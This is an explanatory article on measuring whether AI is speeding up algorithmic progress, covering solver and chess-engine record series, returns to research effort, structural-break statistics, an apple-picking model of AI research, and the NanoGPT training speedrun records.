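# How to tell whether AI is speeding up algorithmic progress: the evidence from speedruns, solvers, chess engines and complexity theory

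## What algorithmic progress is and how it was measured before AI took part

Algorithmic progress means getting the same result with less computation, or a better result with the same computation, by improving the method rather than the hardware. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for a task, such as sorting a list, planning delivery routes or choosing a chess move. Programmers and mathematicians have looked for procedures that take fewer steps since the first computers, and in some fields they have kept a record series, which is a dated list of the best results on one fixed task.

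AI systems now write software and prove theorems, so one would expect them to speed up algorithmic progress, and the record series should show it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, surveyed seven series in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) and found no clear acceleration in any of them. How much weight that finding deserves depends on what the series measure and how much work it took to keep them improving before AI was involved.

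### Better methods and faster machines

Suppose a job takes 60 minutes. A new computer that does three times as many operations per second finishes it in 20. A new method that needs half the operations finishes it in 30 minutes on the old computer. With both, the job takes 10 minutes, because the two gains multiply (3 × 2 = 6). Only the factor of 2 is algorithmic progress, and researchers can measure it by running both methods on the same computer.

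In a much-quoted real case from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and software of 1988 took about a minute by 2003 (*big problems with big iron*, 2011). insideHPC's *When Better Code Beats Moore's Law* (2011) breaks this speedup of roughly 43 million into a factor of about 1,000 from faster processors and 43,000 from better algorithms. Gurobi (2017), a company that sells solvers (programs that find the best solution to a problem stated as equations, limits and a goal), published times for what looks like the same problem on one fixed machine. The 1988 version of the solver CPLEX took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds.

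The multiplication is a simplification, though. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested it on SAT solvers, which try to set the true-or-false variables in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. They ran three old and three modern solvers on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019, with 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems each solver solved.

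| SAT solver | On the 1999 computer | On the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Old solvers on the new computer solved 71 to 93 problems, while new solvers on the old computer solved 77 to 106. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. But the benefit of newer hardware depended heavily on the solver: twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp solve three more problems and let MapleSat19 solve 118 more.

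How much a method helps can also depend on the size of the task. If an old method needs n² steps to handle n items and a new one needs 100n, the new one takes just as many steps at 100 items but a hundredth as many at 10,000. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a similar pattern in training neural networks. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has an advantage over the older LSTM design that changes with the amount of computation. The paper also reports that progress at small scales had been far slower than people had assumed. Any single figure for efficiency therefore applies only to a particular size of task.

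### Why the charts are logarithmic

CPLEX became about 480 times faster between 1988 and 1997, and about 90 times faster again between 1997 and 2003. Its speed grew at nearly the same rate in both periods, by a factor of 2.0 per year in the first and 2.1 in the second. This is hard to see on a chart with an ordinary linear scale. If the vertical axis shows solving time, almost all the progress seems to happen in the first period, when the time fell from a month to an hour and a half. If it shows speed, the curve stays near the bottom for years and then rises steeply.

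On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. If efficiency A starts at A₀ and grows by the same fraction g every year, then after t years

A = A₀ × (1 + g)^t, and so log A = log A₀ + t × log(1 + g).

The second equation describes a straight line, and the yearly rate of improvement sets its slope. A lasting acceleration would make the line steeper.

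Whether progress appears to be speeding up depends on how it is measured. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, warned that "progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other measure". If programmers double the speed of a chess program at regular intervals, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its Elo rating rises in a straight line on an ordinary chart, because Elo behaves like a logarithm of computing speed. (Elo is a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of points each will score.)

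### An early comparison of fields

Katja Grace wrote that report as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to get a first idea of how fast a software mind might improve. It gathers readily available data on SAT solvers, chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning solvers, and machine learning. The units have little in common. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs about one stone of handicap a year. The largest number anyone had factored grew by 5.5 digits a year. SAT solvers needed roughly 10% less time each year, while some planning solvers doubled in speed.

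Some of these gains came from faster computers. After roughly correcting for that, Grace estimated that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. On a logarithmic scale, this means that while hardware became four times as fast, better algorithms added a further speedup of two to four times. The speedup on Grötschel's planning problem was well above that range, and Grace thought the problem was very likely chosen for its large speedup.

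The data were poor in ways that still matter for anyone looking for a change of pace. On one set of SAT contest problems, solving times fell by 13% a year between 2007 and 2009 and by 36% a year between 2009 and 2011, so the pace nearly tripled long before language models could write a solver. The contest also changed computers in 2011, though Grace doubted that this explained the whole difference. In chess, a Swedish rating list moved to faster machines in 2008, at about the time a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, so the list's big jump combines the effects of both. On another list, all the top programs lost around 200 points at the start of 2012. The older programs were still on the list, so the drop was probably due to a change in how it calculated ratings.

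Selection was also a problem. Grace took the physics examples from a document that was apparently making the case for funding such simulations, and SAT problems that people picked after the fact showed much faster progress than the contests did. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, a later summary, repeats the 50 to 100% estimate "with low confidence" and does not update it for developments since 2013. The estimate is dated and too rough to serve as a baseline for the 2020s.

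### Returns to research effort

Most of Grace's data were about outputs. A straight line on a logarithmic chart gives no clue to how many people it took to keep the line straight, and that number may have been rising all along. Economists who study research use a formula for this. In its simplest form it is

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

where A is efficiency, R is research effort, and β (beta) measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If β is zero, the same effort buys the same percentage gain for ever. If β is above zero, every success makes the next percentage point dearer.

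Take β = 1. The growth rate is then R divided by A, which means that each unit of effort adds the same fixed amount to A, however large A already is. Say that the first doubling, from 1 to 2, costs ten researcher-years. The doubling from 2 to 4 has twice the distance to cover and costs 20, the next costs 40 and the one after that 80. A team that stays at ten people needs one year for the first doubling, then two, then four, then eight, and its curve on the logarithmic chart flattens out. To double efficiency every year, the team has to grow from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80. (For other values of β, each doubling costs 2^β times as much as the last.)

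In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

AI can help a lot without changing the slope of the trend. Suppose it arrives in the fourth year of the example, when the next doubling takes 80 researcher-years. Hiring has stalled at 40 people, and AI systems do the work of another 40. Efficiency doubles that year, as it did the year before, so the line on the chart stays straight. Without AI, the doubling would have taken two years.

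The formula also implies that a single boost from AI, however large, can't permanently raise the growth rate of efficiency. Suppose the human team keeps doubling every year and AI matches its work from the fourth year on, so that total effort each year is twice what it would have been. In the first year with AI, efficiency triples instead of doubling. It grows by a factor of 2.33 the next year and 2.14 the year after, and the factor keeps falling towards 2. Efficiency ends up nearly twice what it would have been without AI, but grows at its old rate. For a lasting change in that rate, total effort has to keep growing faster than before.

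How large β is in practice is hard to say. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted a fuller version of the formula to real software:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) adjusts for duplicated work and other reasons that twice as many researchers may not get twice as much done in a year. The ratio r = λ/β is the "returns to research effort". When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, efficiency grows r times as fast as effort.

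Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They measured efficiency by converting its Elo gains into equivalent savings in computation, with about 99 points counting as a doubling. They measured effort by counting the tests that developers ran each day on proposed changes. The fit gave β of about 0.48, λ of about 0.39 and r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At those values, each time Stockfish's efficiency doubles, the project needs about 2.3 times as much testing to keep improving at the same pace, which is a little worse than in the worked example.

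For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues put r at about 3.5, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 6.9. The central estimate would mean that effort has to rise by only about 22% for each doubling of efficiency. It rests on a single data point, a doubling of efficiency every two years. Erdil's team inferred this rate from the finding of Fichte and colleagues that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from the usual assumption that hardware doubles every two years. The contest results in Grace's report, where solving time fell by 10% per year, would imply a doubling about every six and a half years. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a plainer account of the same research, gives more weight to the chess estimate because its data are better.

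Even the chess estimate is fragile. Simply dividing the growth of Stockfish's efficiency (55% a year) by the growth of testing (23% a year) gives an r of 2.4, about three times the fitted value from the same data. It is also unclear whether effort should include only the people on the project or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs, along with the computers they use for experiments. Progress may also cause effort, since people may put in more work when a field looks promising.

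A steeper line doesn't prove that AI helped either, because improvements sometimes just become easier to find. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) credits AI labour with much of the recent speed-up in AI research, but attributes some of it to progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

### AI in the product and AI as the researcher

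Stockfish's record contains one conspicuous jump, in 2020, when the engine began using a small neural network to judge positions, a technique called NNUE. AI caused the jump in the sense that a neural network is AI and made the engine much stronger. But the network was used only to play chess, and had no part in proposing, coding or testing the change.

A language model that proposes faster code for the engine is instead doing the researcher's job. METR found only one change to Stockfish's main code credited to a language model, a July 2026 patch that made the program 0.6% faster. Unlike the 2020 jump, this patch is an example of AI doing the research, although the jump is enormous on a chart of playing strength and the patch is too small to see.

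Progress in training AI is easier to confuse with progress made by AI when the task is to train a neural network as fast as possible. Every entry in such a contest produces an AI system, even if people devised the method without AI's help. An entry is evidence that AI is speeding up algorithmic progress only if an AI system, alone or with people, helped find the better training method.

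## How to test a series of records for a change of pace

No record series is perfectly straight, even on a logarithmic chart, so an analyst needs a rule for telling an upward bend from ordinary scatter. The usual rule is to fit the records with a single line, then with two lines that meet at a breakpoint, and check whether the two-line fit is better by more than chance would explain.

### One line or two

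Let y be the logarithm of efficiency and t the time in years. The single line is

y = a + b × t

where b is the baseline rate. The second fit allows the slope to change at the breakpoint T:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

The last term is zero before T and grows steadily after it, so c is the change of slope. This fit is always at least as close to the records as the single line, because setting c to zero gives that line.

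To find out whether the improvement is large enough to matter, the analyst measures how far each record lies from the line, squares the distances and adds them up. Call the total S₁ for the single line and S₂ for the bent one. With n records,

F = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₂ / (n − 3))

The formula subtracts 3 from the number of records because the second fit estimates three numbers, a, b and c. Suppose a series has ten records, S₁ is 0.20 and S₂ is 0.10. Then F = 0.10 / (0.10 / 7) = 7. If the true line has no bend, F exceeds 5.59 in 5% of series of this length, so by the usual 5% standard a value of 7 counts as a change of slope. Hansen's 2012 lecture for economists, *Structural Breaks*, presents this kind of comparison, the Chow test, as the classic method for a break whose date is known.

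Modeling a one-time jump requires another term, which adds a step up at T without changing the slope, so the lines before and after T no longer meet. An analyst who omits this term can easily mistake a jump for a steeper slope, especially when only a few records follow the jump.

### Choosing the breakpoint

If nobody knows when the pace changed, an analyst can try every possible date and keep the one with the largest F, but this makes false alarms more likely because random scatter can look like a bend at any of the dates. In twenty independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the inflation is smaller than that, but still serious. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, calculated how much higher the threshold must be to compensate. For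 a change in one quantity, such as the slope, in a long series, the threshold is 3.79 if the analyst fixes the date in advance and 8.68 if the analyst searches the middle 70% of the series. The F of 7 in the example is therefore significant only if the analyst fixed the date in advance.

Short series make the problem worse. Hansen searched about fifty years of quarterly American GDP figures, roughly 200 entries, for a break. The standard formula gave a p-value of 0.008, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a result less than 1% of the time. When Hansen instead compared the result with simulated series that had no break, the p-value rose to 0.106, which is not significant. Many record series have far fewer than 200 entries.

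Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how often a search for a breakpoint gives false alarms. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability and wrote a procedure that finds the best breakpoint and reports an acceleration if the later slope exceeds the earlier one by a set factor. On simulated data with no acceleration, the procedure reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. It had no significance test, which must account for part of this. On the real data, it put a break in April 2024, with a slope 1.95 times as steep afterwards, just short of their threshold of two. They recommend the procedure only for picking out cases that deserve a closer look.

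A test can account for the fact that the break date was found by searching. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI models design machine learning experiments and looked for a break in the trend across models released since 2023. They tried every release date that left at least three models on each side and kept the largest F. Then they ran the same search on 3,000 artificial series, built from a single straight line and the real data's scatter, to see how large an F turns up when there is no break.

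For one of Jaffe and Sherburn's measures, how little computation a model needs to match a human expert, the largest F was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand artificial series produced an F that large. The doubling time fell from 14 months before the break to 3 months after it. For the other measure, the quality of the model's final result regardless of computation, F peaked at the same date but reached only 7.2. Since 12% of the artificial series produced an F at least that large, they kept a single line with a doubling time of 14.6 months. The two measures therefore gave different answers about whether AI had sped up, even though they came from the same experiments.

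It is simpler to fix the breakpoint in advance, based on something outside the series, such as the release of the first model able to do useful research. This also makes the estimate more precise. In *TasteVal*, holding the date at 11 December narrows the 95% range for the doubling time after the break from 1.7–5.0 months to 2.3–4.8 months. But a wrong date mixes fast years with slow ones, which makes the change look smaller than it was.

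The analyst should also fix the baseline period. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares the policies of AI companies, warns about baselines that move forward with the data. If progress accelerates continuously, a moving baseline gets steeper too, and a break may never appear even though the pace has risen a great deal. A fixed baseline can still mislead if researchers were already using AI during the baseline period.

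### How long a doubling can stay hidden

For a program with one release a year, an even simpler test compares the average gain before the breakpoint with the average gain after it. Suppose each release makes the program 10% faster on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so that about two-thirds of the gains fall between 5% and 15%. After four baseline years, the true average gain doubles to 20%, with the same standard deviation.

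A two-sample t-test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error. If the gains come out exactly at their expected values, then after n further releases

t = (20 − 10) / (5 × √(1/4 + 1/n))

The table compares this with the value t must exceed to be significant at the 5% level. The last column gives the chance that the test detects the doubling, allowing for the scatter in real gains.

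| Releases after the change | Expected t | t needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 3.18 | 24% |
| 2 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 42% |
| 3 | 2.62 | 2.57 | 56% |
| 7 | 3.19 | 2.26 | 81% |

The expected result first becomes significant after three releases, but even then the test misses the doubling almost half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes seven years of waiting. A doubling is a substantial change. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that one of Anthropic's safety thresholds is a doubled rate of progress in AI capabilities overall, if automated research could plausibly explain it.

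A change of pace can be detected sooner when there are more data points per year. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of AI capabilities, with many models a year and moderate noise. Their procedure detected the change within two or three months, although it also often produced false positives. Detection time depended much more on the amount of noise than on the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half its usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

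Hansen notes that the search tests have little power to detect breaks near the end of a series, and recommends excluding the first and last 15% from the search. In a series of evenly spaced records from 2013 to 2026, the last 15% covers about two years, which is most of the period in which one would look for an effect of AI.

A result that falls short of significance may still be right. METR measures how long a task can take a human and still be completed by AI models, and at first found that this length had doubled every seven months. METR also suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024, but had only six data points to support this. *METR Time Horizons* reports that a 2026 update with new tasks and more models confirmed the suspicion.

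### Why record series are awkward data

The t-test assumes that the gains are independent and that their average changes only at the breakpoint. Record series often violate both assumptions.

A record list contains only successes. When a record stands for a year, the list doesn't show whether hundreds of people tried to beat it or nobody did. More attempts will usually produce more records, even if no single attempt has become more likely to succeed. If a contest becomes popular in the month a new AI model comes out, its records will come faster even if the model doesn't help.

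Records also come in bursts, because one good idea often makes several others work and a new record attracts new entrants. Ten records from one busy month are much weaker evidence of the long-run pace than ten spread over several years, but an ordinary fit gives both sets the same weight.

Early records in a new contest can fall quickly because entrants bring in methods already worked out elsewhere, without discovering much themselves. METR attributes most of the 2024 progress in the NanoGPT training contest to this kind of catching up. A baseline that includes such a period is too steep, so a real acceleration later may only bring the pace back up to that baseline.

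In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied 1,731 world records in 25 categories of video-game speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a game in the least time. The typical improvement shrank in proportion to about n^(−1.3), where n is the improvement's place in the sequence. Their fitted curve puts the first improvement at about 12% of the record time and the ninth at less than 1%. Because each gain tends to be smaller than the last, a straight line may be the wrong thing to expect even if nothing unusual happens. In such a field, as in the research formula, AI could help a great deal even if it only keeps progress steady.

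A few of the 25 categories also switched suddenly from slow progress to fast. Language models are an unlikely cause, because the data end in October 2022, before ChatGPT. None of the series had more than one such break, and Erdil and Sevilla thought there were too few breaks to test any theory about them. Machine learning records were too scarce to show whether gains there shrink in the same way, since even the benchmark with the longest history, out of 435, had only 13 improvements.

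### Two attempts to find an acceleration

METR's survey, dated 14 August 2026, used an informal test. METR's researchers marked January 2026 as the point from which AI's effects might become visible, and judged by eye whether the slope changed there. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the researchers audited the results but warned that mistakes probably remained. They counted every public advance, whether or not its discoverers credited AI, so the charts include work by people who used AI without mentioning it, but not advances that companies kept private.

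Seven of the series concern algorithms: the NanoGPT and CIFAR-10 training contests, a prize for compressing text, the Gurobi solver, a public library of solver problems called MIPLIB, the Stockfish chess engine, and the exponent for matrix multiplication. None showed a clear acceleration. In computer security, by contrast, the maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in all of 2025 and 36 between 1 January and 24 June 2026, about eight times the earlier pace.

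A change like cURL's is obvious without an F-test, but a doubling of pace in a yearly series is harder to detect. By August 2026 such a series had at most one release after the January breakpoint, and in the worked example the test detects a doubling from a single release only 24% of the time. If all seven series had been like the example, and all had doubled in pace, independent tests would still have missed all seven about 15% of the time. Some of the seven have many more records than the example, so a steady slope in those is better evidence that nothing changed.

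*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is more formal and covers a different kind of data. It examines four measures of what AI models can do: Epoch AI's own index of general capability, METR's task lengths, an index of mathematical ability, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

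Epoch's researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. One curve could have a single breakpoint if this improved a statistical score that penalises extra parameters. Another fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and to all other models. A flexible curve will always fit past data well, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. They fitted the curve to the early data, measured its error over the following six months, added one more data point and repeated the process. They also ran versions with interpolated daily values, because a period with many model releases can otherwise look like a period of fast progress.

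Three of the four measures had accelerated. The pair of separate lines fit best overall, with reasoning models starting with a one-time jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the precise growth rate remained uncertain. On WeirdML a single straight line fit best, possibly because developers had not trained their models for such conditions. But that series also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

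These findings don't contradict METR's, because a model can become more capable when its developer spends more on computation, which is not algorithmic progress. The acceleration also doesn't show that AI was doing the research. Epoch connects it with reasoning models and with the training methods and extra computation that came with them. That makes it similar to Stockfish's jump in 2020, which came from adding a neural network to the engine, so that AI was part of the product.

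### Jumps and slopes

Both studies were looking mainly for a steeper slope. AI might leave a different mark. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can reach any apple, given time. An AI agent is a cheap, fast robot that can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples still on the tree is

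remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach (it has nothing to do with the λ in the research formula earlier). The amounts spent on people and agents are x_H and x_A, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second the high ones, which only people can. Taking out the common factor gives

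remaining = e^(−r_H x_H) × [λ × e^(−r_A x_A) + 1 − λ]

People's work is in the factor outside the brackets, and agents' work is in the part inside. That part can't fall below 1 − λ, however much a company spends on agents.

Suppose agents can find 30% of the remaining improvements, and people reduce the remainder at a logarithmic rate of 0.2 a year, or about 18% annually. Once the agents have found everything they can, the remainder has fallen by 30%, which would have taken people alone ln(1/0.7) / 0.2 = 1.8 years. After that, the remainder shrinks by about 18% a year, as it did before, so the new line on a logarithmic chart is parallel to the old one. Running the agents again achieves nothing, because they have already found every improvement they can reach.

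Cunningham and Shetty show, though, that a company should switch back to people before agents have picked all the low apples, once another dollar spent on people brings as much progress as another dollar spent on agents. If agents find low apples ten times as fast as people for the same money, the company should switch when agents have picked about three-quarters of the low apples. The remainder then falls by 22% instead of 30%, which is worth 1.3 years.

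Cunningham and Shetty describe two kinds of older models of AI-assisted research. In some, AI makes human researchers more productive, for instance by taking over some of their tasks. In others, it replaces them with equally able machines, whose number is limited only by the cost of computation. In both kinds, total research effort rises and progress stays faster. The table shows how much of the original remainder would be left if AI cleared the lower 30% at once, and how much if it instead doubled the effective number of researchers.

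| Years after AI arrives | No AI | One-time jump | Doubled effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 1 | 82% | 57% | 67% |
| 2 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| 3 | 55% | 38% | 30% |
| 4 | 45% | 31% | 20% |

After two years, the series reaches nearly the same level with either kind of help, and an analyst with only a few records could not tell which kind it was. The results diverge later. The doubled slope in the last column assumes that a given effort always removes the same fraction of what remains. If improvements get harder to find, as in the research formula, the effect of a single boost on the slope fades over time.

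The straight lines in the model describe the time or cost that can still be removed, but a record list gives the total, which may include a part that no method can remove. As the records approach that minimum, their line on a chart flattens, with or without AI.

The premise that agents find only easy improvements rests on evidence up to the spring of 2026. Cunningham and Shetty describe agents' gains until then as mostly shallow, such as replacing slow loops with faster library calls, and give a very rough estimate that they were worth between a week and a month of professional work. By October, the best model in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Opus 5.5, was matching the experts' results with less than half the computation. None of the 540 model submissions that they classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Each attempt was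 limited to 40 hours on one processor, so the comparison doesn't show whether models or experts would be better at finding deep ideas over months or years.

Agents can also extend their own reach. When they improve the algorithm behind AI itself, each round of improvements makes the next generation of agents more capable. Cunningham and Shetty find that this process can sustain itself without people if there are enough improvements just beyond the agents' current reach, in which case the jumps need not die away.

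Separate jumps may add up to a smooth line. Cunningham and Shetty point out that new models, and new software for running them, arrive at short intervals, and that each human discovery opens up further improvements for agents to find. People also use language models in their own work, which raises the slope without a jump. If a new generation of agents appears every six months and each one removes another 10% of what remains, the two jumps add 0.21 to the yearly rate of 0.2, so over several years the series looks almost exactly as if research effort had doubled. The timing would differ, because the gains would bunch together soon after each release and the old slope would return if new models stopped finding further improvements. A series with one record a year is too coarse to show the bunching.

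## The NanoGPT and CIFAR-10 training speedruns

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The official list names AI systems that helped set a record, so it shows at least some of AI's contribution.

### The rules of the NanoGPT contest

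The contest started from a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trained a copy of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model (2019) in 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, fixed the chips and the target quality and let contestants change nearly everything else. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) sets the target as a loss of at most 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The loss is lower when the model gives more probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next in text it hasn't trained on. At a loss of 3.28, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27.

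Entrants may redesign the network and the training method, but they can't alter the stream of text. Identical runs end with slightly different losses, so entrants have to repeat theirs often enough to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. The recorded time excludes compiling the program, which takes about seven minutes and is now several times longer than the training.

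The measurements are not perfect. Jordan doesn't require repeat runs for changes that only make the same calculations run faster. Records 22 to 25 were accepted under this waiver, and probably all missed the target slightly, with an average loss of 3.281. Jordan let them stand because the likely cause was a change in the organisers' own code. Machines with the same chips also differ in speed. A student team rented eight H100s and needed 85.9 seconds for a program that takes about 81.8 seconds on the official machine (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). That 5% difference is larger than the gain from most recent records.

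### What the records changed

The best-known record is the third, from October 2024, which introduced an optimizer called Muon and cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. An optimizer is the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights, the numbers it learns. The weights form matrices, and a change to a matrix is a sum of independent directions, a few of which are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon makes all the directions about equally strong, so the model also learns from the weak ones.

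An exact calculation of the directions would take too long, so Muon scales the matrix down until no strength exceeds 1 and then applies a short formula five times. Its effect on each strength s is

s → 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A strength of 1 ends at 0.70, so the tenfold difference almost disappears. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from the same text and adds less than 2% to the running time. The developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted Muon.

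Other large gains took less invention. Record 12, in November 2024, cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03 by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released software tool for attention, the part of a network that relates each token to earlier ones. Late records could still contain new ideas. In January 2026, ClassicLarry added a table in which the program looks up each pair of neighbouring tokens, and fed the result into every layer of the network (*New Record*, 2026). This and a bug fix saved 5.6 seconds.

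Most of the speedup came from needing less text. By October 2025, training was 19 times faster than at the start and used 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, nearly 14 times fewer. Faster processing of each token accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4.

### Where the ideas came from

In April 2026 a researcher at METR used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to classify all 77 records by the origin of the main idea. Imported ideas, which contestants took directly from a paper or software library, contributed a factor of 6.7 to the speedup. Ideas they adapted from existing work contributed 3.0, and ideas they invented in the contest contributed 1.6. The factors multiply to about 32, which matches the total of 31 apart from rounding.

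On a logarithmic scale, imports account for 55% of the progress and inventions for 14%. Muon's first record sped up training by a factor of 1.26, which leaves a factor of only about 1.27 for all the other inventions. Inventions became more common over time, from one in the first 20 records (Muon) to about a third of the later records.

METR also sorted the records by depth, or how hard the idea was to think of. A shallow record might come from upgrading a library or adjusting a setting, while a moderate one comes from adapting a known technique in a way that takes expertise. A deep record contains a novel idea or a non-obvious transfer from another field, and a breakthrough is new research that others adopt widely, such as Muon. Shallow and moderate records together sped up training by a factor of about 21, which is nearly 90% of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

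The categories involve judgement, but the large share of imports supports METR's view that the contest's early progress was mostly catching up.

### The records credited to AI

By April 2026 the official history credited AI agents with a part in four records. Each record came from a company's purpose-built research system, and the history also credited a person for each one.

| Record | AI system | Developer | What changed |
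|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Hiverge AI | Division of work among chips, control of connections that skip layers, number format |
| 60 | Locus | Intology | Several steps of the loss calculation merged into one |
| 69 | Aster | Aster Lab | More efficient access to the chips' memory |
| 72 | Station | Dualverse AI | Higher minimum learning rate, short passages of text first |

Hiverge's record, set in September 2025, cut the time from 2.656 minutes to 2.625, a gain of 1.9 seconds or 1.2%. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a "training speedup" of 1.6 for Aster, 1.3 for Hiverge and 0.9 for Locus on its page *Training Speed Optimization on NanoGPT Speedrun (record)*. The page gives no unit, but percentages fit Hiverge's gain best. Even if the figures are seconds, no gain is above 2%. If Station's gain was similar, the four records together shortened training by about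 5%, over a period in which the total time halved.

METR rated all four as shallow or moderate. These ratings are weak evidence that agents lack deep ideas, because recent human records looked much the same. Station also found a bug that people had missed for months, which made the compiled program ignore one of its settings. We don't know how many failed attempts lay behind each record, how much computation the agents used or how closely people directed them. By August METR had counted a fifth AI-attributed record, and judged that AI's share of the overall progress was still fairly small.

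### Four periods, several verdicts

The pace of different periods is easiest to compare as a halving time, the time it would take to halve the record at that pace:

halving time = length of period × ln 2 / ln(speedup)

The table applies this to the dated list in *Modded-NanoGPT*, METR's figure for March 2026 and the student team's result of May 2026.

| Period | New records | Training time (minutes) | Speedup | Halving time |
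|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 to 26 January 2025 | 20 | 45 to 2.93 | 15.3 | 2 months |
| 27 January to 31 August 2025 | 7 | 3.01 to 2.81 | 1.07 | 6 years |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 49 | 2.81 to 1.43 | 1.97 | 6–7 months |
| March to late May 2026 | about 5 | 1.43 to 1.35 | 1.06 | 2–3 years |

The second period starts at 3.01 minutes because the organisers re-timed the standing record under new rules and with newer software. Without this correction, training time would seem to have fallen by only 4% during the seven-month lull, instead of nearly 7%.

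Whether progress sped up after September 2025 depends on the period used for comparison. It was about ten times as fast as in the lull, but slower than over the whole history up to the end of August 2025, catch-up included, when the record time halved every 3.7 months. The lull's start date also matters. Moving it from 27 January 2025 to 1 January adds four records set in quick succession, which reduces the lull's halving time from six years to 21 months and the later acceleration from tenfold to threefold.

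Neither baseline is good. Progress in the first eight months was mostly catching up, and the lull included almost four months without a record, perhaps only because few people were trying. The size of the gains is more informative. The average record cut the time by 13% in the first period, 1.0% in the lull and 1.4% between September 2025 and March 2026. Records in that last period were therefore only slightly bigger improvements than those in the lull, but they came about seven times as often.

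ClassicLarry, who set a first record in July 2025, accounts for a good part of that, with seven of the 13 records set in September and October. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from that summer and autumn, with rough estimates of what each saved, none of them more than four seconds. METR (2026) estimates that a further 1% gain costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, so a few people with enough free time could change the pace of the whole series.

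### AI help that the list doesn't show

METR thinks uncredited AI use could conceivably have caused the faster progress of late 2025 and early 2026. The student team's record shows how this can happen. The three students, who were in a course at Yale, took ideas from recent papers, the leaderboard of a similar OpenAI contest, and research sessions with two language models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They tried about two dozen changes, most of which made training slower or worse.

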